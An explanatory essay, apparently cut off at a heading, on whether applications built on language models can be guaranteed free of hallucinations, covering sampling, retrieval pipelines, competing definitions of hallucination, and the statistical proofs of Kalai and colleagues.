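# Can an application built on a language model be free of hallucinations for its users?

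## What is being claimed when an application is called hallucination-free?

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and continues it. Chatbots, coding tools and products for lawyers, banks and insurers are built on such models. The models' output is fluent whether or not it is true. Engineers call a model's confident statement a hallucination if it is false or if nothing in the model's sources supports it. Some companies sell applications built on these models as free of hallucinations, but critics reply that the way a language model works makes this impossible.

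Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, covered both sides of the dispute in a short post on 9 December 2023. "In some sense, hallucination is all LLMs [large language models] do," he wrote, in a passage that Simon Willison (2023) reproduced on his weblog. Karpathy called the models "dream machines". In his account, a prompt starts a dream that usually goes somewhere useful, and people call it hallucination only when it strays into falsehood. A search engine, by contrast, returns existing documents and so can never produce anything new. He described the model as "100% dreaming" and the search engine as "0% dreaming", as quoted in The Decoder's *Here is an interesting take on LLM hallucinations by Andrej Karpathy*.

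Later in the post, Karpathy conceded that people who complain about hallucination mean the assistant, a product like ChatGPT. Neowin's *Bug or a feature?* quotes his description of the assistant as "a lot more complex system than just the LLM itself". He thought that the assistant does have a hallucination problem and that its makers should fix it. This is consistent with the first half of the post only if a product can have a property that the model inside it lacks.

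### How a model produces text

A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list called the vocabulary. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) describes the model as a function that takes any finite sequence of tokens and returns a probability for each token in the vocabulary. Software draws one token from those probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the function again on the longer text, repeating this for every token in the answer.

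Suppose an employee eight months into a job asks a chatbot how many weeks of parental leave the company gives. The current handbook grants six weeks in the first year of service and sixteen after that, but the model's training data never included the handbook. The output so far runs "You are entitled to", and to keep the arithmetic small, let the vocabulary hold only three candidates for the next token: "twelve" with a raw score of 4, "six" with 3 and "sixteen" with 2. A formula called the softmax, which *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) sets out, turns the scores into probabilities:

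p(v) = exp(z_v / τ) / Σ_u exp(z_u / τ)

Here z_v is the score of token v, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and τ is the temperature, a number that the operator chooses. At τ = 1, the formula gives "twelve" 67 percent, "six" 24 percent and "sixteen" 9 percent. At τ = 0.5, "twelve" rises to 87 percent, and its probability approaches 100 percent as τ approaches zero. Operators can also use top-k sampling, which keeps only the k most probable tokens and gives all others probability zero (*The Novelty Horizon H_N*, 2026). With k = 2, "sixteen" is excluded.

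These settings control how much the answer varies between runs. They add no information about the handbook, and in this example the setting that allows the least variation produces the wrong answer every time.

The scores come from training, which has two main stages. In the first, called pre-training, developers feed the model an enormous collection of text and adjust its internal numbers so that it predicts the text better. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts. The result is a base model. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that no statement in the collection is labelled true or false, so the model has only examples of fluent language to fit. It can learn spelling from these examples because spelling follows rules, but it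 can't work out an arbitrary fact such as a stranger's birthday or one company's leave policy. When a fact is missing, the most probable continuation is still a fluent and confident-looking answer, according to the textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026).

Post-training, the second stage, makes the base model usable. Developers train it on selected examples, then apply reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises bad ones. The reward may come from human ratings or, in mathematics and programming, from automatic checks. Post-training removes many errors, including common misconceptions. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that models still guess after this stage because most of the tests developers use to compare them give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know". They asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for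 Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

### What an application adds

The employee uses the model only through an application. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers and reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents to find the boundary between a model and a system. They propose that a model consists of trained parameters and their architecture, and that a system consists of the model plus other components, including an interface. A recital of the EU's AI Act, in *AI Act Documents*, similarly states that models are essential components of AI systems but "do not constitute AI systems on their own". In this sense, GPT-5 is a model and ChatGPT is a system. The application is everything between the user and the model: search, tools, checks,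 fixed rules and the screen.

Most applications that answer questions about documents now use retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Lewis and Perez (2020) introduced the term in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* for a language model joined to a searchable index of Wikipedia. They found that this combination produced more specific and more factual text than a comparable model working from its parameters alone. They trained their model for this purpose, but the term now covers any system that inserts search results into the prompt, usually without showing them to the user.

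In such an application the question about parental leave passes through several stages:

1. **Retrieval.** The application has already cut the company's documents into passages and indexed them. It looks for the passages closest to the question and, if all goes well, finds the paragraph on leave. In other designs the model's output contains a structured search request; the surrounding software runs the search and adds the result to the text that the model continues.
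2. **Generation.** The application places the paragraph and the question in one prompt, and the model continues it token by token, exactly as before. The word "six" now appears in the prompt next to "first year of service", which should raise its score far above that of "twelve".
3. **Checking.** Another program, often a second language model, scores how well the passage supports the draft. If the score falls below a threshold, the application searches again or declines to answer. Răduță, Velicu and colleagues (2026), in *Zero Hallucination, by Construction*, describe this sequence of retrieving, generating and scoring as the mainstream pattern of 2026.
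4. **Display.** The employee sees "six weeks", perhaps with a link to the handbook, or a message that the application could not find an answer.

Each stage can fail in a different way. Retrieval may bring back a superseded handbook that gave everyone sixteen weeks. The answer "sixteen weeks" is then grounded, meaning that its cited source supports it, but false. Or retrieval may find the right paragraph, but the model gives a newcomer the figure for longer-serving staff. That answer is misgrounded, meaning that its cited source does not support it. The checker may pass a bad draft or block a good one. The display may show a correct number but mislead the employee by leaving out the condition "in your first year".

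### Two readings of "models always hallucinate"

Karpathy's first sentence is about process: the model produces "six" and "twelve" by the same procedure, and only a comparison with the handbook distinguishes them. jcuenod (2025) takes the same view in a personal blog post, arguing that people judge whether an output is a hallucination and that retrieval does not change what the model does. jcuenod therefore calls the idea that RAG solves the problem "completely mistaken".

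The premise is true, but the conclusion does not follow. A true sentence is still true even if the procedure that produced it also produces false ones, so the employee who reads "six weeks" has received correct information. If every output counts as a hallucination regardless of its content, then any application that displays model text hallucinates by definition, and calling an output a hallucination no longer gives users a reason to avoid it.

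Other people who use the slogan mean something about chance: whatever the prompt, a false output might come. Răduță and colleagues write that a model can generate unsupported text "on any input". For plain sampling this follows from the softmax, since an exponential is never zero. Every token keeps some probability at every step, and so does every false sentence that the vocabulary can spell. Post-training need not change that. *Learning Representations through Token Prediction* (2026) studies a simplified version in which the tuned model maximises a reward r while staying close to the base model. The solution to that problem has the form

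p_post(v) ∝ p_base(v) · exp(r(v) / λ)

where λ sets how strongly the base model holds the tuned one back. The reward multiplies each probability by a positive factor. A finite penalty makes a false token rarer and never impossible.

Top-k sampling makes most tokens impossible, so the argument from the softmax fails for an application that uses it. At temperature zero, sampling is ideally deterministic, so a given prompt yields either a true answer every time or a false one every time. But the operator still does not know in advance which prompts will yield false answers, so determinism hardly helps an application that receives thousands of new questions a day.

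Read this way, the slogan is a real objection to trusting the model alone, but it doesn't address what happens when ordinary software comes between the model's draft and the reader. A program that looks up "parental leave, first year" in a table and prints the entry does not sample its answer from a distribution, even if a model helped to interpret the question.

### Three claims under one label

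"Hallucination-free" may mean that the model never errs. Hardly anyone in the field defends this claim. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists generating text without false statements "with very high reliability" among the things that most experts agree general-purpose AI cannot do, and OpenAI wrote in September 2025 that GPT-5 still hallucinated, though less than its predecessors. Even a model that never erred would not be enough, because it would faithfully report sixteen weeks if it were given the superseded handbook.

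A more modest claim is that the application never shows an error. The model may still produce false drafts, as long as something stops each one before it reaches the screen. Vendors tend to advertise something like this. Acurai, in *100% Hallucination-Free AI*, promises a product that "eliminates 100% of hallucinations in LLM-generated outputs". The company Superficial, in its entry in an Australian government directory, offers "complete hallucination elimination" through configurable workflows and claims 99.5 percent factual accuracy in one pass. Peter Elias, the founder of the start-up Probably, has set a target of roughly 99.99 percent, according to *Probably Raises $9M to Build a Hallucination Filter for AI Models* (2026).

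Even if an application rarely makes errors, the chance that it never makes one shrinks with use. If each answer has a 0.01 percent chance of containing an error, and errors are independent, an application that gives ten thousand answers has about a 63 percent chance of making at least one. According to beSpacific's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026), Damien Charlotin, who tracks the marketing of legal software, found that most of the main vendors had overclaimed about hallucinations and eventually backtracked, at least implicitly.

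An application can also easily satisfy the claim by answering nothing. One that responds to every question with "please ask the personnel department" never shows an error about parental leave. A promise about errors therefore means little without the application's coverage, which is the share of questions it answers.

Răduță and colleagues, who work at the software company FlowX.AI, defend a still weaker claim. They ask for a system in which a hallucination cannot reach the user "unnoticed, unflagged, or uncorrected", and they propose a layered design called HALO to achieve it. An application meets this standard if it never shows an *unmarked* error. It could show the employee "sixteen weeks" with a warning that no current document confirms the figure. But an application could also meet the standard by printing a warning under every answer, which wouldn't help anyone find the errors. The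 claim is therefore meaningful only if correct answers mostly appear without a warning.

### Who holds what

People who call hallucination inevitable usually point to how language models predict text. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026), which presents a framework for managing the risk in settings such as banking, states that hallucinations "cannot be completely eliminated" because language models predict plausible sequences without verifying them, and because the world changes after training ends. Others who hold this view rely on mathematical proofs.

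Others disagree, including Răduță and colleagues, who say that a system can enforce what a model cannot. Kalai and colleagues prove that base models must make certain errors, but they reject the wider conclusion. Their trivial counterexample is a program with a fixed database of questions and a calculator, which outputs "I don't know" to everything else. Both sides accept that such a program is possible, but they disagree about how far an engineer can widen the range of questions it answers before errors return.

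Others doubt that "hallucination" is still a useful term. Willison quotes the digital-literacy researcher Mike Caulfield, who calls it "nearly worthless" now that people apply it to any mistake a model makes. Astral Codex Ten's *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations* proposes "guesses" instead, arguing that training rewards lucky guesses and does not punish unlucky ones. Researchers use the word as inconsistently as the public does. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) audited papers with "hallucination" in the title from five leading conferences and found that only 35 percent define it as a confident or plausible error. The disagreement matters to buyers because a vendor who promised answers faithful to the documents has kept that promise when the application reports sixteen weeks from the superseded handbook, even if an employee took it as a promise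 of true answers.

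## What does "hallucination" mean, and which meanings can a guarantee use?

The vendor's definition of "hallucination" determines whether "sixteen weeks", taken from a superseded handbook, counts as one. Computer scientists have used the word for several different things since the 1980s, and a promise that is easy to keep under one definition can be impossible under another.

### Where the definitions come from

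In psychiatry, a hallucination is a vivid perception without an external stimulus. Pearson (2024), in *Why "Hallucination"?*, traced two early borrowings of the word in computing, one of them in text processing. In a 1982 Cambridge doctoral thesis, *Automatic summarising of English texts*, Tait criticised a text-parsing technique called FRUMP because it could find a text that fitted its expectations whatever the incoming words were. Tait called this the hallucination of matches. Tait also objected that FRUMP gave no sign of trouble, and thought a system in such difficulty should probably produce no analysis and report that it could not process the text.

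The other borrowing is in image processing. Eric Mjolsness's 1985 thesis describes a network that first learns to produce clean, fingerprint-like patterns from random input, a stage Mjolsness named hallucination. In 1999 Simon Baker and Takeo Kanade presented software that sharpens low-resolution pictures of faces, and they described all the pixels it added as hallucinated. To them, hallucination was a useful technique. Pearson would like the public to use the word this way for chatbots too because, as Karpathy also argued, right and wrong answers come from the same process.

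Research on language models mostly took the other approach. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) begins its history of the term with machine translation. In 2019, researchers in that field found that altering an input sentence could produce a translation unrelated to it. They called such translations hallucinations, judging them against the source text.

In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) defined a hallucination in a summary as any span of words that the input document doesn't support. Paraphrases and anything a reader can infer from the document don't count. An intrinsic hallucination misrepresents material in the document, and an extrinsic one adds material that isn't there. One of their test articles reported that Zac Goldsmith had entered the race for London mayor, with Sadiq Khan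 as the likely main rival. One program called Khan a "former London mayor", which is an intrinsic hallucination. Another dated the election to 2016, which is an extrinsic hallucination because the article never mentions the year. Since the year is correct, they called this a factual hallucination.

Maynez and colleagues then had three annotators judge each of 2,500 one-sentence summaries of BBC articles, some written by programs and some by journalists. More than 70 percent of the summaries contained hallucinations. Most of these were extrinsic, and over 90 percent of the extrinsic ones were wrong. The journalist who summarised the Goldsmith article had also added "2016", which counts as a hallucination by the same standard. Maynez and colleagues reported that researchers disagreed on whether a summary may contain true additions, and argued that such additions are acceptable if they improve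 the summary. A year later, *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (2021) put factual and non-factual hallucinations in separate classes.

Chatbot users often ask questions without supplying a document to check the answer against, and researchers began to use "hallucination" for fluent text that is false about the world. Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, calls the older standard faithfulness, meaning adherence to the input, and the newer one factuality, meaning correctness regardless of the input. The meaning of "extrinsic hallucination" changed too. Cossio uses it for text that is inconsistent with the training data or with reality, and Kalai and colleagues use it in much the same way. The correct "2016" is therefore an extrinsic hallucination in the 2020 sense but not a hallucination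 in the 2025 sense.

A summary can be faithful to its source and still be factually wrong. In December 2024, Google's AI Overview, a generated summary above the search results, described a sequel to the Disney film *Encanto* that did not exist and gave a release date for it. Willison traced the details to a wiki where fans invent sequels. Some readers objected to the word "hallucination" because the model had correctly summarised the page it received. Willison agreed that this was not a classic model hallucination, but blamed Google's system for making untrue statements about the world. On this view, the application hallucinated even though the model's summary was faithful to its source.

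Other definitions also require the falsehood to seem plausible to a reader. Merriam-Webster's definition, quoted in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), is "a plausible but false or misleading response". Kalai and colleagues write of "overconfident, plausible falsehoods". The condition matters in practice because, according to the survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), modern language models err in fluent and coherent prose, whereas early ones often produced nonsense that anyone could spot.

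Kim and colleagues argue that nearly all model output is now plausible, so plausibility no longer distinguishes hallucinations from other output. They would define hallucination by confidence instead, and they count a response as confident if it does not explicitly express uncertainty. Under this definition, "I'm not sure, but maybe twelve weeks" is not a hallucination, even though twelve is wrong. They surveyed 24 first authors of hallucination papers, and 23 agreed that researchers should distinguish confident errors from expressed uncertainty, but only four had done so in their own work.

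That gap can distort claims about products. Kim and colleagues tested seven detectors that rely on signs of uncertainty. The detectors gave their highest average hallucination score, 0.61 out of 1, to responses that admitted doubt. The two kinds of confident error averaged 0.54 and 0.43. A vendor using such a tool could report a high detection rate while mainly catching answers that already carried a warning. The definition also has a loophole, because an application that opens every answer with "I'm not sure" never hallucinates under it, however often it is wrong.

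Caulfield complains that this spread of meanings has made the word nearly worthless. In a passage that Willison quoted in September 2025, Caulfield says that "hallucination" originally described something strange and specific, which was models inventing things that neither appear in nor follow from any known source. Caulfield's example was Google's AI mode, which usually handled a misidentified photograph correctly but sometimes repeated the online misinformation about it. Caulfield did not count the wrong answers as hallucinations, because they summarised their sources correctly. The *Encanto* case was of the same kind, yet Willison, who had defended calling it a hallucination, now endorsed Caulfield's complaint.

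The complaint is fair as a description of usage, but Caulfield's narrow meaning would let a vendor call an application hallucination-free even if it repeated errors from the web. Users need protection from those errors too, whatever they are called. Liu and colleagues think banning the word is unrealistic and propose that anyone who uses it state what they are judging the output against.

### If every output is a hallucination

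In the process sense, any application that displays model text hallucinates by definition, which also makes measuring its hallucination rate pointless. An application that gets half its answers wrong and one that gets one in ten thousand wrong both have a rate of 100 percent.

People who defend this sense reply that a correct answer from such a process is still luck. KMWorld's *On Chat AI and BS* compares a model to a person in the desert who constantly hallucinates oases, where there sometimes happens to be a real one. The writer Tante, whom de Vries quotes, says that some of the output "might accidentally be true". Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes* rejects the hallucination metaphor but similarly observes that nothing in the process checks whether the text is true. If they are right, a low error rate shows only that an application has been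 lucky, which is a poor basis for a guarantee.

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate*, give this reply a philosophical form. They argue that the transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, relates tokens only to other tokens, whereas people understand words against the background of a world in which they live. This idea comes from the philosopher Martin Heidegger, who held that time, mood and practical concern shape how things can make sense at all. A person who knows when Aristotle and Galileo lived can rule out that Aristotle learned from Galileo. In a model, the two names occur near similar words, so a prompt that assumes Galileo taught Aristotle may produce a fluent account of it. Since the model must always produce another token, it has no built-in way to withhold an answer. They therefore define hallucination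 as "fluent but ungrounded continuations" and regard it as a consequence of the design.

They anticipate the objection that models often get things right. They answer that text preserves traces of how the world works, and that a model reproduces a correct statement when the prompt activates those traces, but a similar prompt may fail another time. Success and failure have the same cause, so retrieval, tools and filters can mask hallucination without removing it. They concede that current models are less likely to fail on the Aristotle prompt, but attribute this to the filters.

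Experiments by Kim and colleagues partly support this argument. They re-asked questions that two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, had failed to answer correctly, varying the wording, instructions and sampling settings. For 62 percent of these questions, at least one variation produced the right answer without any added information, and correctness that depends so much on phrasing looks accidental.

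The same experiments count against the premise that a model cannot decline to answer. "I don't know" is a continuation that a model can produce. For 36 percent of the failed questions, the models were wrong under every variation and never expressed doubt. When the researchers added an instruction that allowed "I don't know", that share fell to 4 percent. The drop shows that the models can abstain, but it overstates how reliably they do, because a single admission of doubt was enough to remove a question from this group.

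"Luck" also has a testable meaning. A correct answer is right by luck if it would have been the same had the fact been different. Suppose the company raises first-year leave from six weeks to eight and replaces the handbook. If an application reads the new paragraph and now answers "eight weeks", it would be odd to call that a coincidence, even if the model lacks lived experience. How reliably it follows such changes has to be measured. An application that answers from the model's parameters alone would still answer "six weeks", so its answer before the change was right only by luck.

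If ordinary code checks each draft before the reader sees it and blocks any that disagrees with the current handbook, every displayed figure agrees with the handbook by design, even if the model guessed it. Ackermann and Emanuilov would call this masking. That may be an accurate description of the model, but if the check never fails, the user still gets everything the vendor promised.

Their argument does leave vendors with an obligation. A record of correct answers gives no assurance about the next one unless something ties the answer to the fact. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Loki's Dance of Illusions*, tried to build this requirement into a definition. They call a response a procedural hallucination if all its statements are true but no item in the training data supports any of them. With D for the set of true statements and X for the facts in the training data, the condition is

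every s in the response belongs to D, and no x in X supports s.

The reasoning is that such correctness is coincidental. But under this condition, only training data can support an answer. If an application takes the answer "six weeks" from a handbook published last month, no training item supports it, so the best-founded answer the application could give counts as a procedural hallucination. The condition would suit an application better if X were the material the application consulted.

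### A definition that names its reference

Liu and colleagues try to fit the older definitions into one scheme. They observe that a summarisation researcher and a question-answering researcher disagree because each assumes a different standard of truth without saying so. Their definition makes the standard explicit, in five steps:

1. Choose a reference world W. Formally W = (S, H, R), where S is a set of possible states, H a set of possible histories such as instructions and earlier dialogue, and R the rules that say which combinations are admissible. In practice W can be a document, a database, a simulator or a running program.
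2. State the view V(W, x), which is the part of that world available to the model for the input x. In a retrieval application, this includes the passages in the prompt.
3. Fix a conflict policy P, which says which source prevails when two disagree.
4. Break the output y into a set C(y) of separate claims that the user can see.
5. Assign each claim c a value T(x, c) under W and P, which is true, false or unknown.

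The output hallucinates with respect to W and P exactly when

there is a claim c in C(y) with T(x, c) = false.

In one example, a news article reports quarterly revenue of $2.1 billion against an expected $2.3 billion. A summary of the article says that the company exceeded expectations with revenue of $2.1 billion. W is the article, and P makes it the only authority. The revenue figure matches the article, but the claim about expectations contradicts it, so the summary contains a hallucination.

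The conflict policy can change whether an answer counts as a hallucination. Suppose a passage says that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, but when asked where Holmes lives, the model answers that he is fictional and has no real address. That answer is a hallucination if the passage takes precedence over outside knowledge, and correct if the real world does. Similarly, in the leave question, "sixteen weeks" is true if W is whatever handbook the search returned, but false if W contains both handbooks and P gives precedence to the newer one.

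The view, V, helps to find the cause of an error but does not excuse it. In another of the paper's examples, a model without any documents names Haruki Murakami as the winner of the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, which went to Jon Fosse. The answer is a hallucination because it contradicts W, even though the model could see nothing of W. (The formal text has P reconcile sources within V, which would leave P nothing to work on here, but the example makes the intention clear.) Judging the answer against W suits the user of an application, who gains nothing from hearing that the search missed the right page.

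Liu and colleagues defend the scheme against three rival views. The first holds that hallucination is a matter of confidence, and that a model solves it by abstaining when unsure. They reply with the example of a software agent that must click a "Submit" button on a web page but has formed a picture of the page without the button. If the agent is well calibrated, it says that it is unsure how to proceed, so it asserts nothing false but still fails the task. The example shows that abstaining doesn't make an agent competent. But under their own definition the agent has not hallucinated, so a vendor can meet the definition with a system that abstains, although the system will then handle fewer requests.

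Better retrieval, the next proposed solution, helps but does not solve the problem. It enlarges V, which helps most when W consists of separate facts in documents. A model can still misread a passage or mishandle a conflict between two passages. Retrieval also does not help when the answer requires inference, as with the question of whether birds could still fly if gravity doubled.

Others say that each field has its own working remedies and needs no common definition. Liu and colleagues answer that a common definition explains why a remedy works in one field and fails in another. Retrieval greatly reduces errors about documented facts but does little for errors about running code, where W is the state of the program. A common definition also explains how a model can become more faithful in its summaries but less accurate about the world, since the two tests use different references. This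 is useful for diagnosis, but an engineer with a single product may need only a clear statement of that product's W and P.

They admit several limits. Someone must decide how to divide an answer into claims, and different divisions can give different verdicts. Hedged claims need extra rules, because the scheme covers "X is 70 percent likely" but not "X is likely true". Open-ended questions have no complete reference, so W has to be a bounded and dated source, such as a snapshot of Wikipedia or a set of clinical guidelines. A test then measures consistency with that source, not absolute truth. Policies for handling disagreements between sources can also be subjective.

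The definition is also broader than Liu and colleagues intend. They want to reserve "hallucination" for errors that come from a wrong picture of the world, and to exclude those of a model that is uncertain but has learned to sound sure. Their formal condition cannot make that exclusion because it refers only to the displayed claims and the reference. This is an advantage for a guarantee, because a customer or a court can compare a sentence with a handbook but could not establish what picture of the world lay behind it.

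### Claims that the reference cannot settle

In one example from Liu and colleagues, a user asks for the capital of Freedonia, a country invented for a 1933 Marx Brothers film. The application retrieves a document which states that Freedonia is fictional and has no real capital. The model still outputs the name of a capital, a location on the east coast and a national population of two million. The claims about the capital and its location are false under W. The population claim has the value "unknown" because no document mentions a population.

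The whole answer counts as a hallucination because it contains false claims. An answer with only the population figure would have passed, even though the model invented that figure just as it invented the capital. Liu and colleagues intend this result. They hold that when a claim cannot be judged, an evaluator should mark it as unknown or ambiguous and not automatically treat it as a hallucination.

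There is a case for their leniency, because references are incomplete and many true statements are missing from them. The year 2016 in the Goldsmith summary, for example, was correct and helpful. A rule against all unsupported statements would penalise the model for gaps in the references.

The other approach is to require support for every claim. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) defines hallucination as unfaithful information that is "not fully grounded or verifiable", which leaves little room for claims that nobody can check. In the notation above, an answer fails the stricter rule when

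there is a claim c in C(y) with T(x, c) ≠ true.

The two rules differ only on unknown claims, but they give a vendor opposite incentives. Under the lenient rule, a vendor can gain by shrinking the reference W. Removing the only document that contradicts a claim changes the claim from false to unknown, and if W is empty, no claim is false, so every answer counts as free of hallucinations. (Removing only some documents can backfire, because an outdated one that remains may then make a correct claim count as false.) Under the stricter rule, if W is empty, every answer that makes a claim counts as a hallucination. The vendor can then answer more questions only by adding records to W, which users would also want.

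The annotators' results from 2020 also favour a strict definition. They judged over nine in ten unsupported additions to be wrong, which gave readers good reason to distrust any they saw. The annotators studied only news summaries, written by programs far weaker than today's, so the proportion for a current application could be very different. Even if it were much lower, the user would have no way to tell a true addition from an invented one, because nothing on record shows which is which.

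An application under the stricter rule must delete useful background that is missing from its documents, and it may have to refuse questions that a well-informed person could answer. The vendor can reduce this problem by displaying unsupported claims with a clear mark, but this again raises the question of how many marks a reader will tolerate. The rule also doesn't correct errors in the reference. If W is the fan wiki, its claims about the *Encanto* sequel still count as supported.

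### One shop, three answers

An invented example shows how the definitions divide. A shop's help page says that customers can get a refund within 30 days. The shop has since changed the rule to 14 days, and its order system applies the new limit, but nobody has updated the page. The shop's records give no reason for having a limit. A customer asks the shop's chatbot about refunds on three occasions, and the chatbot, whose search covers only the help page, answers each time without any hedge:

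- "You have 30 days", which it takes from the help page.
- "You have 14 days", which the model produces from memory and against the page.
- "We limit refunds because opened goods lose their value quickly", which nothing in the shop's records confirms or contradicts.

The table shows whether each answer is a hallucination. The last two rows use the same reference and policy.

| Definition | "30 days" | "14 days" | The reason |
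|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported by the source, here the help page (Maynez and colleagues) | No | Yes | Yes |
| False of the world | Yes | No | Undecided |
| Confident falsehood (Kim and colleagues) | Yes | No | Undecided |
| Process sense | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| False under W and P, where W is the help page (Liu and colleagues) | No | Yes | No |
| False under W and P, where W adds the order system and P lets it prevail (Liu and colleagues) | Yes | No | No |
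| Not supported under W and P, where W adds the order system and P lets it prevail | Yes | No | Yes |

If the help page is the only reference, the answer that would cost the customer a refund passes and the correct answer fails. A vendor who promises faithfulness to "your documents" is offering this standard unless the contract says which document prevails. The rows for falsehood and confident falsehood give the same result here only because the chatbot never hedges. If it had said "I'm not sure, but I think 30 days", the error would not be a hallucination under Kim and colleagues' definition, but the customer might still return the goods too late.

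All three answers count as hallucinations under the process sense. Of the other senses, only the one in the last row catches both the outdated period and the invented reason. It also correctly accepts "14 days", even though the model never saw the order system and may have guessed. But this chatbot could not have enforced that sense, because a program can compare a draft only with records it can reach. If it checks drafts against the help page alone, it will approve "30 days" and block "14 days". To enforce the last row, the shop must connect the chatbot to the order system, and then the chatbot no longer needs the model's memory of the refund period.

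For a guarantee to be practical, the customer must be able to establish afterwards whether the provider broke it, and the provider must be able to test an answer before displaying it. Under the process sense, any model text breaks the guarantee. Customers care whether a claim is "false of the world", and in the refund case they could prove that it was, but no provider has a complete record of the world to test answers against. A guarantee about confidence is easy to test, but a provider can easily satisfy it with a standing disclaimer. The usable definitions are those that name a reference and a conflict policy, as Liu and colleagues advise application developers to do, combined with the stricter treatment of unknown claims.

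For the shop, such a promise might read: "Every refund period that the chatbot displays is the period in the order system at that moment, and the chatbot makes no other claim about refunds unless a current shop document supports it." Checking the first half only requires comparing two numbers, but checking the second requires judging whether a passage supports a sentence, which is much harder to automate. Neither half protects a customer if an employee types 41 into the order system instead of 14. The chatbot would then display "41 days" and the provider would have kept its promise, so the customer also needs to know who is responsible for the accuracy of the records.

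## Do the proofs that hallucination is inevitable apply to applications?

People who call hallucination inevitable often cite mathematical proofs. If those proofs covered whole applications, the shop could not keep even its modest promise that every refund period on the screen matches the order system. Whether a proof covers an application depends on its definition of hallucination and its assumptions about the system. Some of the proofs are statistical and concern facts that rarely appear in a model's training text. Others come from computability theory, the study of what computer programs can do in principle.

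### Facts that appear only once

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala study arbitrary facts, which follow no rule, such as a stranger's birthday. One of their examples is a sentence about someone who ate a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday because of its good reviews. They define a hallucination as a false statement of this kind. They make their assumptions as favourable to the model as they can: every training document is true and contains at most one arbitrary fact, the world never changes, and the model writes without a prompt.

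Even then, the training data will miss some facts. To estimate how many, Kalai and Vempala use a method that goes back to Alan Turing and that I. J. Good published in 1953. If a birdwatcher records 1,000 birds and 50 of them are the only one of their species on the list, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 5 percent. In the same way, the share of training facts that appear exactly once is a good estimate of how often new text will contain a fact that the model has never seen. With a probability of at least 99 percent over the choice of training data,

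hallucination rate ≥ share of facts appearing once − miscalibration − 300 · |facts| / |possible hallucinations| − 7/√n

where n is the number of training documents. The last two terms are tiny when false statements vastly outnumber true ones and the training set is large. The bound also assumes that unseen statements are, on average, equally likely to be true.

Miscalibration measures how far the model is from being calibrated. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30 percent of the days with a 30 percent forecast. Kalai and Vempala call a language model calibrated if the statements it produces with a given probability appear in real text equally often, on average. A calibrated model must therefore make claims missing from its training data as often as real text does. It cannot distinguish the true ones from the far more numerous false ones, so nearly all of these claims are false.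 *Innovation* (2026), a later paper that adds further lower bounds, restates the result to show that a calibrated model hallucinates at roughly the rate at which new text contains facts missing from its training data.

Despite their paper's title, Kalai and Vempala warn readers not to conclude that hallucination is inevitable. Their bound does not imply that a model must get facts wrong when its training data repeats them. Titles of books and articles, for example, are often repeated because authors advertise their work in many places. Models have still been notorious for inventing references, and Kalai and Vempala suggest other causes, such as limited capacity. They also think this justifies having a model look facts up in a database when it answers.

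More important for applications, they see no clear statistical reason for errors that contradict a document supplied to the model. Anyone who can detect such an error by comparing the output with the document can also filter it out. A wrong answer to the question about parental leave would be this kind of error once the application has put the right paragraph of the handbook into the prompt.

### From writing answers to judging them

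Two years later, Kalai and colleagues derived this bound from a more general one that also covers prompts and answers of "I don't know". They divide all plausible texts into valid texts, V, and errors, E. A text with at least one falsehood belongs to E, and "I don't know" belongs to V. The error rate, err, is the probability that the model's output lies in E, so abstentions count as outputs but not as errors.

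Their idea is that any model that generates text can also serve as a judge of text. Imagine a test in which half the items come from the training text, which is all valid, and half are errors picked at random. For each item, one looks up the probability that the model gives it and calls the item valid if that probability exceeds 1/|E|. Let err_iiv (for "is it valid?") be the share of items that this procedure misjudges. Then

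err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The term δ is a weak measure of miscalibration. It is the difference between how often the model produces texts to which it assigns a probability above the threshold and how often those texts occur in the training distribution.

The proof counts two kinds of mistake by the judge. The first is rating an error too highly, which happens when the model gives that error a probability above 1/|E|. Each error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, so the model generates such an error more than twice as often as it appears in the test. These mistakes therefore add at least twice their share of the test to err.

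The judge may also rate a valid text too low. Suppose such texts make up a share b of the training distribution, and hence b/2 of the test. Low-rated texts must then make up about the same share b of the model's output, give or take δ. Each valid text among them has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so together they make up at most |V|/|E| of the output. The other low-rated texts are errors, which make up at least b − δ − |V|/|E| of the output. This is again twice the judge's error rate from these texts, minus the two corrections, and adding the cases gives the bound.

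The result is useful because statisticians already know much about why classifiers fail. There may be no pattern to learn, or the model may be unsuitable for the task. For example, when Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, it output "2" or "3" in ten trials. The model receives the word as tokens such as D, EEP, SEE and K, which makes letters hard to count. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 listed the letters and correctly counted one D. An application could count them with a line of ordinary code.

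### A worked example with birthdays

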